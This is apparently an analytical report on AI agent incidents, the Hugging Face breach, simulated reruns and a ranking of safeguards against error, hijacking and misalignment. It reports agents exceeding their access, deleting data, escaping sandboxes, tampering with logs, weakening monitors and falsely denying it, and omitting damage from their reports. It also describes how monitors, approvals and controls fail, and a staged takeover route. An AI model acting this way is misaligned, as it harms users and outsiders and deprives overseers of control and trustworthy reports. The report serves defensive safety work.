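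An incident had to score at least 5 out of 9 to be counted, and 516 of the 698 counted incidents scored exactly 5. An incident could get that score with partial evidence, minor misbehavior or some doubt about credibility. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the one that scored 8, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code for a popular Python library. The count also includes open disobedience, which the team calls "scheming-related".

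The Centre also runs a Loss of Control Observatory with AISI funding. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 306 incidents for July 2026 and 158 for June. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), from Ukraine, says the Centre considers the last two months the highest on record. But the Centre's paper counted 319 incidents in the month to March 12, so July could be a record only if the Centre had changed how it counts. The two series therefore shouldn't be joined into one trend. News of the Hugging Face breach also broke in July, which may have prompted more people to post. The observatory warns that its figures depend on how many people use AI tools and how willing they are to talk about problems.

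*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a post from the data-security vendor Cyera, reports 344 verified cases, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort 7,246 records, then reviewed the results by hand. Elsewhere, however, the post describes the 188 as cases that involved companies' live systems, and its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 rather than 188 or 344. Cyera also has a product to sell, and its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series of posts promoting the launch of that product, Agent Guardian.

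Cyera and ROGUE-AI both find that agents often do damage without an attacker. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent collections, because both draw on public reports and include some of the same famous cases, such as the Replit deletion. Adding the collections together would count those cases more than once.

### What reruns can test

A public report usually blames something for the harm, and the blame may be wrong. ROGUE-AI tests it by building two versions of a simulated environment that differ only in the hazard. In the Replit simulation, for example, running the software tests wipes the live database in one version and uses a temporary database in the other. The estimated effect of the hazard is

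P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it).

Across the five models in the main runs, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of runs with a hazard and at most 1% of runs without one. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with a hazard (18%) and 1 of 549 without. The researchers put the hazards in the agent's way, so these aren't accident rates for ordinary work.

Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of 108 simulated incidents, but that figure counts everything they tried. In the main runs, at least one of the five current models caused the harm in 57 of the 108 incidents (53%). The other reproductions came from older or weaker models, or from later changes such as giving agents more turns.

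The reruns suggest that most real accidents are honest errors. Across 164 harmful runs by two of the models, the agent never named the hazard before acting, although a tool had already displayed it in 64 of those runs. When the researchers added a note that stated the hazard and its consequence, all five models did less harm, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in only 1 of 40 runs. An agent that wanted to destroy the data would have had no reason to stop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fits this explanation less well, because in 22 of its 49 harmful runs even a warning just before the harmful step made little difference. The researchers can't tell whether that was carelessness or indifference.

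Simulation is least informative about the incidents closest to misalignment. Three incidents in which agents broke out of tests never recurred in simulation, because nothing in the simulated task gave an agent a reason to take the crucial step. In the rerun of the Medicare incident, agents entered a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs by using a login saved in the browser. The real agent had exploited a flaw that needed no login, so the rerun tested a different way in.

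The team recreated only the start of the Hugging Face breach. They gave 70 agents a task that half of them couldn't finish without a missing key. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted a request for help on it. None did when the same line listed a read-only service instead. This is good evidence that a convenient shared service can get agents to start communicating, but the experiment didn't test how many of them would go on to attack another company.

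### Why nobody can compute a rate

We can't calculate a failure rate from these collections because none of them records the runs in which nothing happened. The 72 harmful incidents would mean a rate of about 1 in 139,000 if they came from ten million runs, but 1 in 139 million if they came from ten billion. ROGUE-AI's incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but people also used agents far more, so the rise doesn't show that agents failed more often per run.

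The number of recorded failures is unreliable too, because the collections contain only what someone noticed and disclosed. Agents often leave the harm out of their reports to users. In ROGUE-AI's simulations, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the damage in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs. A real user who relied on such a message might not have known there was anything to report.

Developers know of many more cases than the public does. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these may be trivial, but they so outnumber the public cases that the latter can hardly be a representative sample. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after the July breach, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed.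 They want independent reporting that also covers agents running on open models, which may have no large developer monitoring them.

Databases built from news stories can also record aggregate statistics as individual incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that turns news coverage into incident records. One entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers the observatory's July incident figures. Another, *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), covers a report by SailPoint, which sells identity-security software, saying that 80% of companies using agents had seen unexpected behavior.

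Incident records also often omit safeguards' successes, because there is usually nothing to report when a permission check stops an agent. Kumar and colleagues found no information about how the safeguards had performed in the sources for 390 of their 487 records. One can't conclude from such records that a safeguard fails often. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, say their counts can't show which vendors are riskier or which controls work. A misaligned agent that hid its actions wouldn't appear in the records either.

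### From accidents to misaligned agents

People who use accident data to prepare for misaligned agents rely on an argument like this:

1. An accident shows that a path was open to an agent with certain access.
2. A misaligned agent with the same access could take that path.
3. So accident records help operators decide which weaknesses to repair first.

An accident is strong evidence that a path is open, provided the report is accurate and nobody has closed the path since. ROGUE-AI's corrections show that reports can be wrong, but most of the corrections concerned dates, amounts and model names.

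A misaligned agent could almost certainly take the same path too. In one incident in ROGUE-AI, an agent sent away about $441,000 in cryptocurrency by mistake. An agent that wanted to give the money away could make the same transfer deliberately, because the wallet would carry it out either way. If anything, an agent acting deliberately should be able to do more harm than one that causes harm by accident.

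These two points justify adding a weakness to the repair list. Ranking the list by number of accidents also requires the doubtful assumption that the weaknesses behind the most accidents are the most useful to a misaligned agent.

Suppose a coding agent has access to a company's live database and an archive of customer contracts. It uses the database every day but never has a reason to open the archive. After a year, the company has had 20 accidents with the database and none with the archive. A misaligned agent trying to avoid attention might well leave the database alone and copy the archive, which the company would put last if it ranked its weaknesses by number of accidents.

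Reporting makes the distortion worse. Suppose there are 100 deletions and 100 quiet thefts. Victims notice 90% of the deletions and 5% of the thefts, and they report half of what they notice. The public record then contains 45 deletions and two or three thefts. Cyera's collection has a similar imbalance, with 65 cases of deletion or destroyed code and 22 of exposed data or secrets. Halamish and Tokarev think companies underreport exposures in particular.

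ROGUE-AI gives another reason to take the objection seriously. Goal overreach accounts for 21 of the 30 incidents in developers' evaluation environments, but only 10 of the 72 with real harm. At least four incidents belong to both groups. Hard tests probably provoke more overreach than ordinary work. But developers also read transcripts from tests, while a user at home mostly sees the result, so some of the apparent accidents in ordinary use may have been deliberate overreach that nobody recognized.

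Accident data is still useful despite this objection. Operators can avoid much of the problem by grouping accidents by the access involved instead of by the damage. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a stray token with broad permissions. Operators who file the case under the token rather than under "deletion" will not only protect databases from deletion but also check what else such a token can do, including actions that are hard to notice. For the same reason, it makes more sense to rank a weakness by the worst harm it would allow than by how often it has caused harm.

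The agents that have knowingly overstepped so far haven't been especially quiet or selective. At Hugging Face they made thousands of failed attempts, and on the German wiki they posted in public. Accident data should be a better guide to agents like these than to a patient agent that plans ahead, so it will become less useful if models become more patient.

The July breach offers a rough test of the argument. By June 2026, anyone following the public cases knew that agents would pick up and use stray credentials, and publicly exposed tokens did help the agents get into Hugging Face. The records were much less useful for predicting how the agents would organize. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, had expected that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had started several helpers, and was surprised to find 1,200 separate agents working in large teams.

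Accident records are much better for identifying weaknesses that need attention than for ruling weaknesses out. A weakness that has never caused an accident might be safe, or it might just lie outside the agents' normal work.

In ROGUE-AI, differences between the simulated incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. This is a good argument for repairing the environment to prevent honest mistakes. It doesn't show that the choice of model matters little for misalignment, because the tests weren't designed to detect differences such as a hidden aim in one model.

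### Cheating on a test, or an early loss of control?

People who agree on most of the facts of the July breach still disagree about what it means. Some think the agents cheated on a test and had no goals beyond that, while others think the breach was an early stage of a much wider loss of control.

OpenAI's technical report supports the narrower reading, though it also calls the incident a "warning shot". It attributes the agents' behavior to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. OpenAI found that the models were over 100 times less likely to hack when run with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions, and saw little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers rather than the program that graded them.

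Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, adds that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails, and that a better test environment might have contained the agents. He still thinks it is a mistake to conclude that the incident wasn't really misalignment. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips is also only doing what it was told, which was to make as many paperclips as possible. Alexander argues that companies train agents to succeed at tasks, so the agents acquire goals based on success and pursue them in ways nobody intended.

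Alexander wrote before the outside investigation and assumed that the agents were trying to get the answers. Many turned out to already have the answers and were trying to fool the scorer, but that fits his argument equally well. He also cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control. He puts the July agents in the first, milder category.

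The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes OpenAI's claim that the circumstances were rare. He argues that training and tests will always contain some impossible tasks because people make mistakes, and that developers make models persistent on purpose because persistence is useful. The messages between agents were unusual, he says, but they resulted from those two conditions, and poor security contributed. He approves of many of OpenAI's repairs but doubts that training away one bad behavior after another will work for long, because he thinks the deeper problem is that the models were looking for ways to cheat at all.

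Later disclosures support Mowshowitz on this point. The agents that used the German wiki and entered the Medicare portal had been looking up statistics, so these incidents required neither a hacking test nor a shared package service.

Cotra's view is the most alarming. She says the breach feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the typical public example of reward hacking from six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or read a hidden answer file. In the route she describes, agents first set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, then weaken the systems meant to detect it and draw in newer models. They gain control as the company hands more of its work to AI. In late August 2026 she wrote that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

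Cotra presents "more than halfway" as an impression, and it also depends on another jump in behavior as large as the last. METR, where Cotra works, judged earlier in the year that the agents in its catalogue were far from able to keep such a deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down. But those agents were older and mostly worked alone, so that judgment may already be out of date. Cotra's stronger point is that the July agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, and could easily have done more if they had tried harder.

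Cotra and OpenAI also give different accounts of the agents' tampering with records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately saw. Cotra says the agents affected some of the logs her team read. Both may be right if they mean different logs, but it matters which logs a future investigator would have to rely on.

In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, places the summer's incidents at Level 2, the middle of a scale from 0 to 4. In the institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, that level covers isolated incidents in live systems, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. Verma (2026), in the institute's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. If so, the absence of worse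 cases from the public record is only mildly reassuring.

Better evidence could distinguish between the two readings. An agent that cares only about its own score should stop trying once that score is secure or can't be saved. Some of the July agents sacrificed their own chances to help the others, which doesn't fit the narrow reading well, although they were still helping to cheat on the same test. An agent that secretly kept its access after the test, or hid its actions from human investigators for some purpose of its own, would be much stronger evidence of a lasting aim. No public case clearly shows either. The closest is probably the notes that OpenAI's models wrote to their future selves.

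The answer affects which repairs are worth making. Removing impossible tasks and fixing the scoring should prevent much of the trouble if agents are mainly cheating, but would leave much of the danger in place if some are acquiring aims that outlast the task.

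## Which safeguards matter most against accidents, hijacking and misalignment?

An operator rarely knows in advance whether an agent will make a mistake, follow planted instructions or pursue its own aim, so the most valuable safeguards help in all three cases. Narrow, short-lived credentials come closest to doing this. Backups protect very well against accidental deletion but can't undo a theft, and no limit on access can stop an agent from doing its assigned work badly.

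### Nine safeguards compared

The rows are ordered from most to least valuable overall. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has tested all nine measures against all three causes of harm.

| Safeguard | Honest error | Subversion | Misalignment | Cost to useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Strong | Strong | Strong, except within assigned work | Moderate: more setup, and some tasks stall |
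| Restricted outbound access | Weak | Strong | Strong | Low for local work, high for web research |
| Isolation | Strong | Moderate | Strong until the agent finds a way out | Moderate: some tests and builds fail |
| Alerts, with authority to stop a run | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Low if false alarms are rare |
| Logs outside the agent's reach | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | High if requests are frequent |
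| Backups the agent can't reach | Strong | Weak | Weak | Low |
| A separate identity for each agent | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Inventory and expiry of jobs | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Low |

Restricted credentials, limits on outbound traffic and isolation matter most because they work even when nobody has noticed a problem. Most other safeguards depend on someone noticing, which is least likely with the agents that try hardest to hide what they are doing.

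### Limits on access

If an agent's credential doesn't permit deleting the live database, the agent can't use it to do so whether it is confused, hijacked or malicious, and the protection works without anyone having to determine which. At Hugging Face, one agent's narrow credential gave it almost no access, while another agent's broader credential let it inspect a whole cluster.

In their ROGUE-AI simulations, Wang and colleagues tested safeguards taken from the incident reports or from vendors. One group of safeguards combined narrow credentials, lists of permitted actions and spending caps. With these in place, the five models did harm in 2% to 5% of runs, compared with 18% to 33% when they faced a hazard without safeguards. The runs didn't all cover the same incidents, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

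These fixes did much worse when the researchers adapted the attacks to get around them, with harm occurring in 98 of 352 runs, or 28%. The checks that failed mostly compared the form of an action with a list, and the adapted attack changed only the form. A narrow credential should be harder to get around, because an account without permission to delete can't delete anything, however the agent phrases the command. Wang and colleagues don't report results for credentials separately, so this is an inference.

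The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, recommends giving agents credentials that expire when the job is complete and forbidding them to change their own privileges. The main drawback is inconvenience, because someone has to set up a credential for each kind of task, and an agent that unexpectedly needs more access for a legitimate reason has to stop and request it.

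Restricting outbound access ranks second because the most serious attacks on outsiders in 2026 depended on that access. Without it, agents couldn't have entered the Medicare portal or attacked Hugging Face. The restriction does much less to prevent mistakes. An agent that deletes its user's home directory, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, needs no connection except the one to its own model.

The simplest version is an allowlist, which permits connections only to named destinations. Each destination needs scrutiny, since a site that accepts edits or uploads can carry messages and stolen data. A more refined approach tracks where data came from. CaMeL, a research design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, turns the user's request into a small program, then records the origin of every piece of data the program handles. Text from a stranger's email could then appear in a summary but couldn't determine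 who receives a payment. In ROGUE-AI, no harm occurred in 141 runs with safeguards that tracked data in this general way, and adapted attacks succeeded in 3 of 62. Most tasks still finished with these safeguards in place.

Isolation confines mistakes as well as attacks, but it fails if the agent finds a flaw in the sandbox or if separate sandboxes share a service. Telling agents not to communicate through a shared service isn't enough. When Wang and colleagues gave agents a shared message board and told them not to message each other, 39 of the 50 agents with an impossible task posted on the board anyway. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. If the operator discards the environment after each task, the next agent won't find notes or keys that the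 last one left there.

### Noticing harm and undoing it

An alert helps only if someone has the authority to act on it and does. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert in June and let the run continue. Alerts are also too slow for some accidents, such as the PocketOS deletion. But in July, OpenAI's agents were on the internet for more than three days before they first ran code at Hugging Face, which was plenty of time to stop them.

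NIST, NSA and CISA recommend deciding beforehand how to respond to particular scenarios and building ways to enforce those responses automatically. This makes sense for clear cases, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test meant to be sealed, because the response then doesn't depend on how alarming the facts look to whoever is on duty.

Logs rank below alerts because they prevent nothing by themselves. But a monitor that relies on a falsified log may raise no alert. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The guidance recommends keeping agents in environments where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

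Two research designs would make tampering with logs visible. In Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme, the software computes a fingerprint of the log after every new record, signs it and sends it to the user. If anyone later changes a record, the fingerprints no longer match. In Ganesan's design, each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it, and the services that the agent uses receive copies of the latest fingerprint. An administrator could still switch off the recording, but others could detect the gap.

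Approval did very well in simulation, where the five ROGUE-AI models did no harm in 135 runs with a simulated user who approved only actions the task called for. Real people are less careful, and they approve whole classes of command in advance or click through requests without reading them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can create an illusion of oversight.

Runs with approval also showed the largest drop in task completion. GPT-5.6-luna finished its task in 7 of 27 runs with approval (26%), against 94 of 234 without any safeguard (40%), though the two groups may have covered different mixes of tasks. Approval is therefore best saved for a few irreversible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

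What exactly the user approves also matters. Wang and colleagues recreated an incident in which a tool changed after its user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to a fingerprint of the tool's description, which the software checked at every use.

Backups are cheap and help with data loss, the most common kind of accident. Of the 72 incidents with real harm in ROGUE-AI, 32 involved data loss and 10 involved disclosure. Good backups could have helped with most of the 32, but only if the agent couldn't reach them. At PocketOS, the volume-level backups were lost along with the live data.

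Giving each agent its own identity and keeping an inventory of agents and their keys stop little by themselves, but other safeguards depend on them. If agents share an account, nobody can revoke one agent's access without disrupting the rest. On June 26, an agent at OpenAI created administrator accounts on the package service, and responders first found evidence of an unauthorized account nine days later. A daily comparison of live accounts with a list of approved ones would probably have revealed the new accounts on June 27. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this kind of check for agents, along with refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on the list. The list must be kept where an agent with stolen administrator rights can't edit it.

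### How the ranking depends on the cause

If honest mistakes were the only risk, backups would matter most, followed by narrow credentials and approval. Limits on credentials and outbound access matter most against hijacking, because an attacker usually wants to extract something or use the agent's authority. Isolation and reliable logs become more important against misalignment, while backups are among the least important safeguards.

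Backups are an excellent repair for deletion, useless against theft, and unreliable against slow sabotage. Suppose an agent can read and change a customer database, and the company copies the database every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. If the agent deletes the database, the company loses at most a day's changes. If the agent sends the database to an outsider, the copies don't help. If the agent quietly alters a few records and nobody notices for 45 days, every remaining copy contains the altered records.

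Approval also becomes less reliable as the agent's intentions get worse. A confused agent will usually describe its plan accurately, so the user has a chance to spot the mistake. A hijacked or misaligned agent might describe a harmful action as routine, or choose one that doesn't require approval.

The safeguards an operator should start with depend on the threats it faces. A small company with one coding agent mostly faces accidents, so it should begin with backups and separate credentials for the live system. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents on hacking tests should begin with isolation, limits on outbound network traffic and a reliable way to stop every run.

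Narrow credentials rank first overall because they rank near the top against accidents, hijacking and misalignment. They also make other safeguards more effective. For example, if an agent can read only one folder, a theft exposes less, and a request for a second folder stands out.

### Why layers must fail independently

Like the two barriers in the earlier example, several safeguards protect best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three controls each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

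0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. If they always fail for the same reason, all three fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third controls add nothing.

Even a fairly rare shared cause does most of the damage. Suppose there is a 2% chance of something that disables all three controls at once, such as a stolen administrator credential. To keep each control's overall failure rate at 10%, each must fail independently about 8.2% of the rest of the time. The chance that all three fail is then

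0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1%. That is roughly 20 times the figure for fully independent controls, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. An operator in this position would gain much more by removing the shared cause than by adding a fourth control that the same credential can disable.

OpenAI's package service was one such shared cause, because it gave the agents both a place to leave messages and a way around the network controls. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls, and that agents may attack the controls themselves.

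Controls that run inside the agent's software are especially likely to fail together. Ganesan describes coding agents that allowed files in the project they were working on to disable their safeguards. The same text could then mislead the model and turn off the protection against a misled model. A permission that the database enforces doesn't have this problem.

One AI model's check on another may be less independent than it seems. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a human for high stakes. If the agents are copies of one model, they may all miss the same danger. Even the five models tested in ROGUE-AI, which came from four companies, tended to agree. All five did harm in 18 of the 108 simulated incidents, none did in 51, and they split on the other 39. Checking an action differs from choosing one, but an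 environment that looks orderly and contains a hidden hazard could mislead both the agent that acts and the agent that checks.

Independent safeguards also aren't enough if an agent can keep trying, because small chances of getting past them add up over many attempts, just as they do over many agents. Failed attempts must therefore trigger a response, which is another reason to prioritize alerts and the authority to stop a run.

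### OpenAI's repairs and tests

On July 20, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound access from its research sandboxes, then removed the package service from them. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI's longer-term repairs closely match the safeguards at the top of the table. High-risk workloads can no longer reach the live internet, directly or through another service, and may use only stored copies of web material for specific kinds of work. They run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network control, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster. OpenAI has also added controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* adds that the company is tightening access to model weights and using significantly more computing power for monitoring.

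Before the breach, OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning focused on employees' use of coding agents. The company has now extended it to training and evaluation. It is also building tools to let responders stop every run of a particular test, and a system to end a test automatically if the people it alerts don't respond soon. Some of the new alarms are decoys that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch.

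OpenAI also tested how these and other safeguards would have affected the agents in July. The results are the developer's own findings.

Running the agents with ChatGPT's standard software and system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's request) had the largest effect, reducing infrastructure compromise more than 100-fold. In preliminary tests with the Codex setup, the rate fell similarly, to less than 1% of the original. The agent's instructions in Codex are to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

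This is an impressive result for such a simple measure, and a good reason to give research models the same instructions wherever the test allows it. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the comparison doesn't show which caused most of the improvement. A hundredfold reduction may also be too little at a large scale. If 30,000 independent agents each had a 1% chance of breaking into something, about 300 would do so. If the chance dropped to 0.01%, only about three would, but there would still be a 95% chance of at least one break-in, and one agent was enough to start the message board in July.

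OpenAI also ran its reviewing agent on transcripts from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is only weak evidence that the reviewer would catch agents that disguise what they are doing.

The most relevant result for the breach itself is about monitoring. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If staff had then followed the new 30-minute rule for serious alerts, they could have stopped the agents most of a day before the break-in.

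But OpenAI designed this system after learning what the agents had done, and its report doesn't give a false alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, a million runs would produce 1,000 false alarms, and tired staff might start dismissing alarms. The July agents also wrote quite openly about their plans. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning will be less useful if later models reveal less of it.

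### Official guidance

Government advice is consistent with much of this ranking, though it is voluntary and rarely ranks measures by priority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe strict adherence to least privilege as critical. They also tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to expand an agent's access gradually, and to prioritize reversibility and containment over efficiency.

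Many companies already let agents work on live databases despite the advice about low-risk tasks, so the rest of the guidance is more useful to them. For example, it recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with the logs, which would help detect damage that agents leave out of their final messages.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten practices in October for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The document uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that compromise the operator's controls. Honest error and misalignment can both count, but hijacking doesn't. This definition suits responders, who have to act before they know why the agent acted as it did.

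Several of the practices address failures from the summer. Organizations should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They should verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents after an incident, which OpenAI did not do adequately on July 7. They should also give outsiders a way to report problems, and look for places where an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

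Other official work is more specialized. In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents should identify themselves and receive permissions. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until December 18. New US guidance, reported on December 3, is for government agencies and critical infrastructure facing attacks that use AI (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

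The Australian Signals Directorate also points readers to a 2026 list of the top ten risks for agent applications from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Such lists help designers check whether they have overlooked a known attack, but are less useful against an agent that invents its own. The Directorate warns in its guidance that existing frameworks may not fully capture threats specific to agents.

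### When good security isn't enough

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because she expects agents to be much more capable in six months and to look for new holes if their motives stay the same.

#### Unknown flaws

Operators can't fix flaws that nobody has discovered, but they can limit what an agent can do by exploiting them. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox gains little if the host machine has no useful credentials and no route to the internet. Monitoring can also detect what an agent does after exploiting a flaw, even if the flaw itself goes undetected.

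OpenAI also plans to have its own models test its environments regularly, much as Anthropic does with its sandboxes. However, developers have to fix the flaws these tests find before an agent exploits them. Cotra is probably right that security alone will only delay the problem, but the delay is still valuable if developers use it to improve training and monitoring.

#### Sabotage within authorized work

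Limits on access can't prevent this kind of sabotage, so the operator has to check the agent's work, using a reviewer who didn't produce it and tests the agent can't change.

Checking a small sample of an agent's changes isn't very effective at catching sabotage. Suppose an agent submits 200 changes, two of which contain sabotage. A reviewer examines a random 10% of them and recognizes sabotage half the time. The reviewer has a 5% chance of catching each bad change, and about a 10% chance of catching at least one. Examining half of all changes raises that to about 44%, so the reviewer does five times the work and is still more likely than not to miss both. It therefore makes sense to review the most sensitive code fully and sample the rest.

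Giving each agent its own identity becomes valuable once the operator discovers a first problem. If the record shows which agent wrote each change, the operator can recheck the work of the agent responsible instead of everything.

#### Persuasion of staff

An agent that can persuade someone to remove a control may not need to defeat it. The agent could describe a dangerous request as routine, or reassure staff who have noticed something odd. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened its safety monitoring and that one had falsely denied doing so.

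Staff should therefore learn what an action will do from a source other than the agent. In Ganesan's design, separate software sends a summary of the action to the approver's own device, and the approval covers only that action. A second approver helps if the two people decide separately. Neither measure works if the people understand the danger and approve anyway, a case Ganesan explicitly excludes. Fixed rules are useful here because they leave the agent no approver to persuade. One such rule would stop any run with a disabled monitor.

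#### Research that needs broad access

Some work can't be done well under tight restrictions. OpenAI turned off safeguards in its hacking tests to measure what its models could do without them. A web research test is less realistic if the agent can see only stored pages.

Researchers can often give an agent wide freedom inside an environment that contains nothing valuable and has no route to other systems. For example, an agent can attack simulated companies without being able to reach real ones. OpenAI's new rules let agents in some lower-risk research fetch live web pages after each case is reviewed, which keeps the exceptions few enough for people to monitor.

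If a project needs both a dangerous model and a live connection, no arrangement makes it safe. The researchers can reduce the risk by running fewer agents for shorter periods, with someone watching who can stop them. They might also decide that the result isn't worth the risk. Delay has real downsides, but much of the harm from an escape falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, so the developer has a reason to underestimate that harm.

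### What training can add

All four problems become less serious if the agent has no tendency to exploit them. Only training could prevent sabotage within authorized work at its source, since the other measures have to catch it afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers training agents to prioritize security and to rank their operator's instructions above text from strangers.

Training seems to have helped more against hijacking than against accidents. In ROGUE-AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm in 138 runs with planted instructions, but it did harm in 26% of runs without an attacker. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, shows some progress on accidents. Across 63 simulated incidents, it did harm in 12% of the runs with hazards, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models in the main tests on the same incidents. That is still far too often to rely on training without backups.

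OpenAI is adding examples about unauthorized access to its early training data and using more reward models (programs that score behavior) to discourage cheating and unsafe actions. It is also setting thresholds at which staff must intervene during a training run. Perhaps the most useful step is to stop rewarding such behavior. OpenAI's research model had earned rewards for probing systems outside its tasks. With the same scoring, a better sandbox would have confined the model while it kept learning to escape.

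One weakness of training as a safeguard is that all copies of a model share it, so their failures aren't independent. Training can also make monitoring a less independent safeguard. If developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating or may learn what the monitor misses, like Google DeepMind's hypothetical insider trader. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only to check the finished model.
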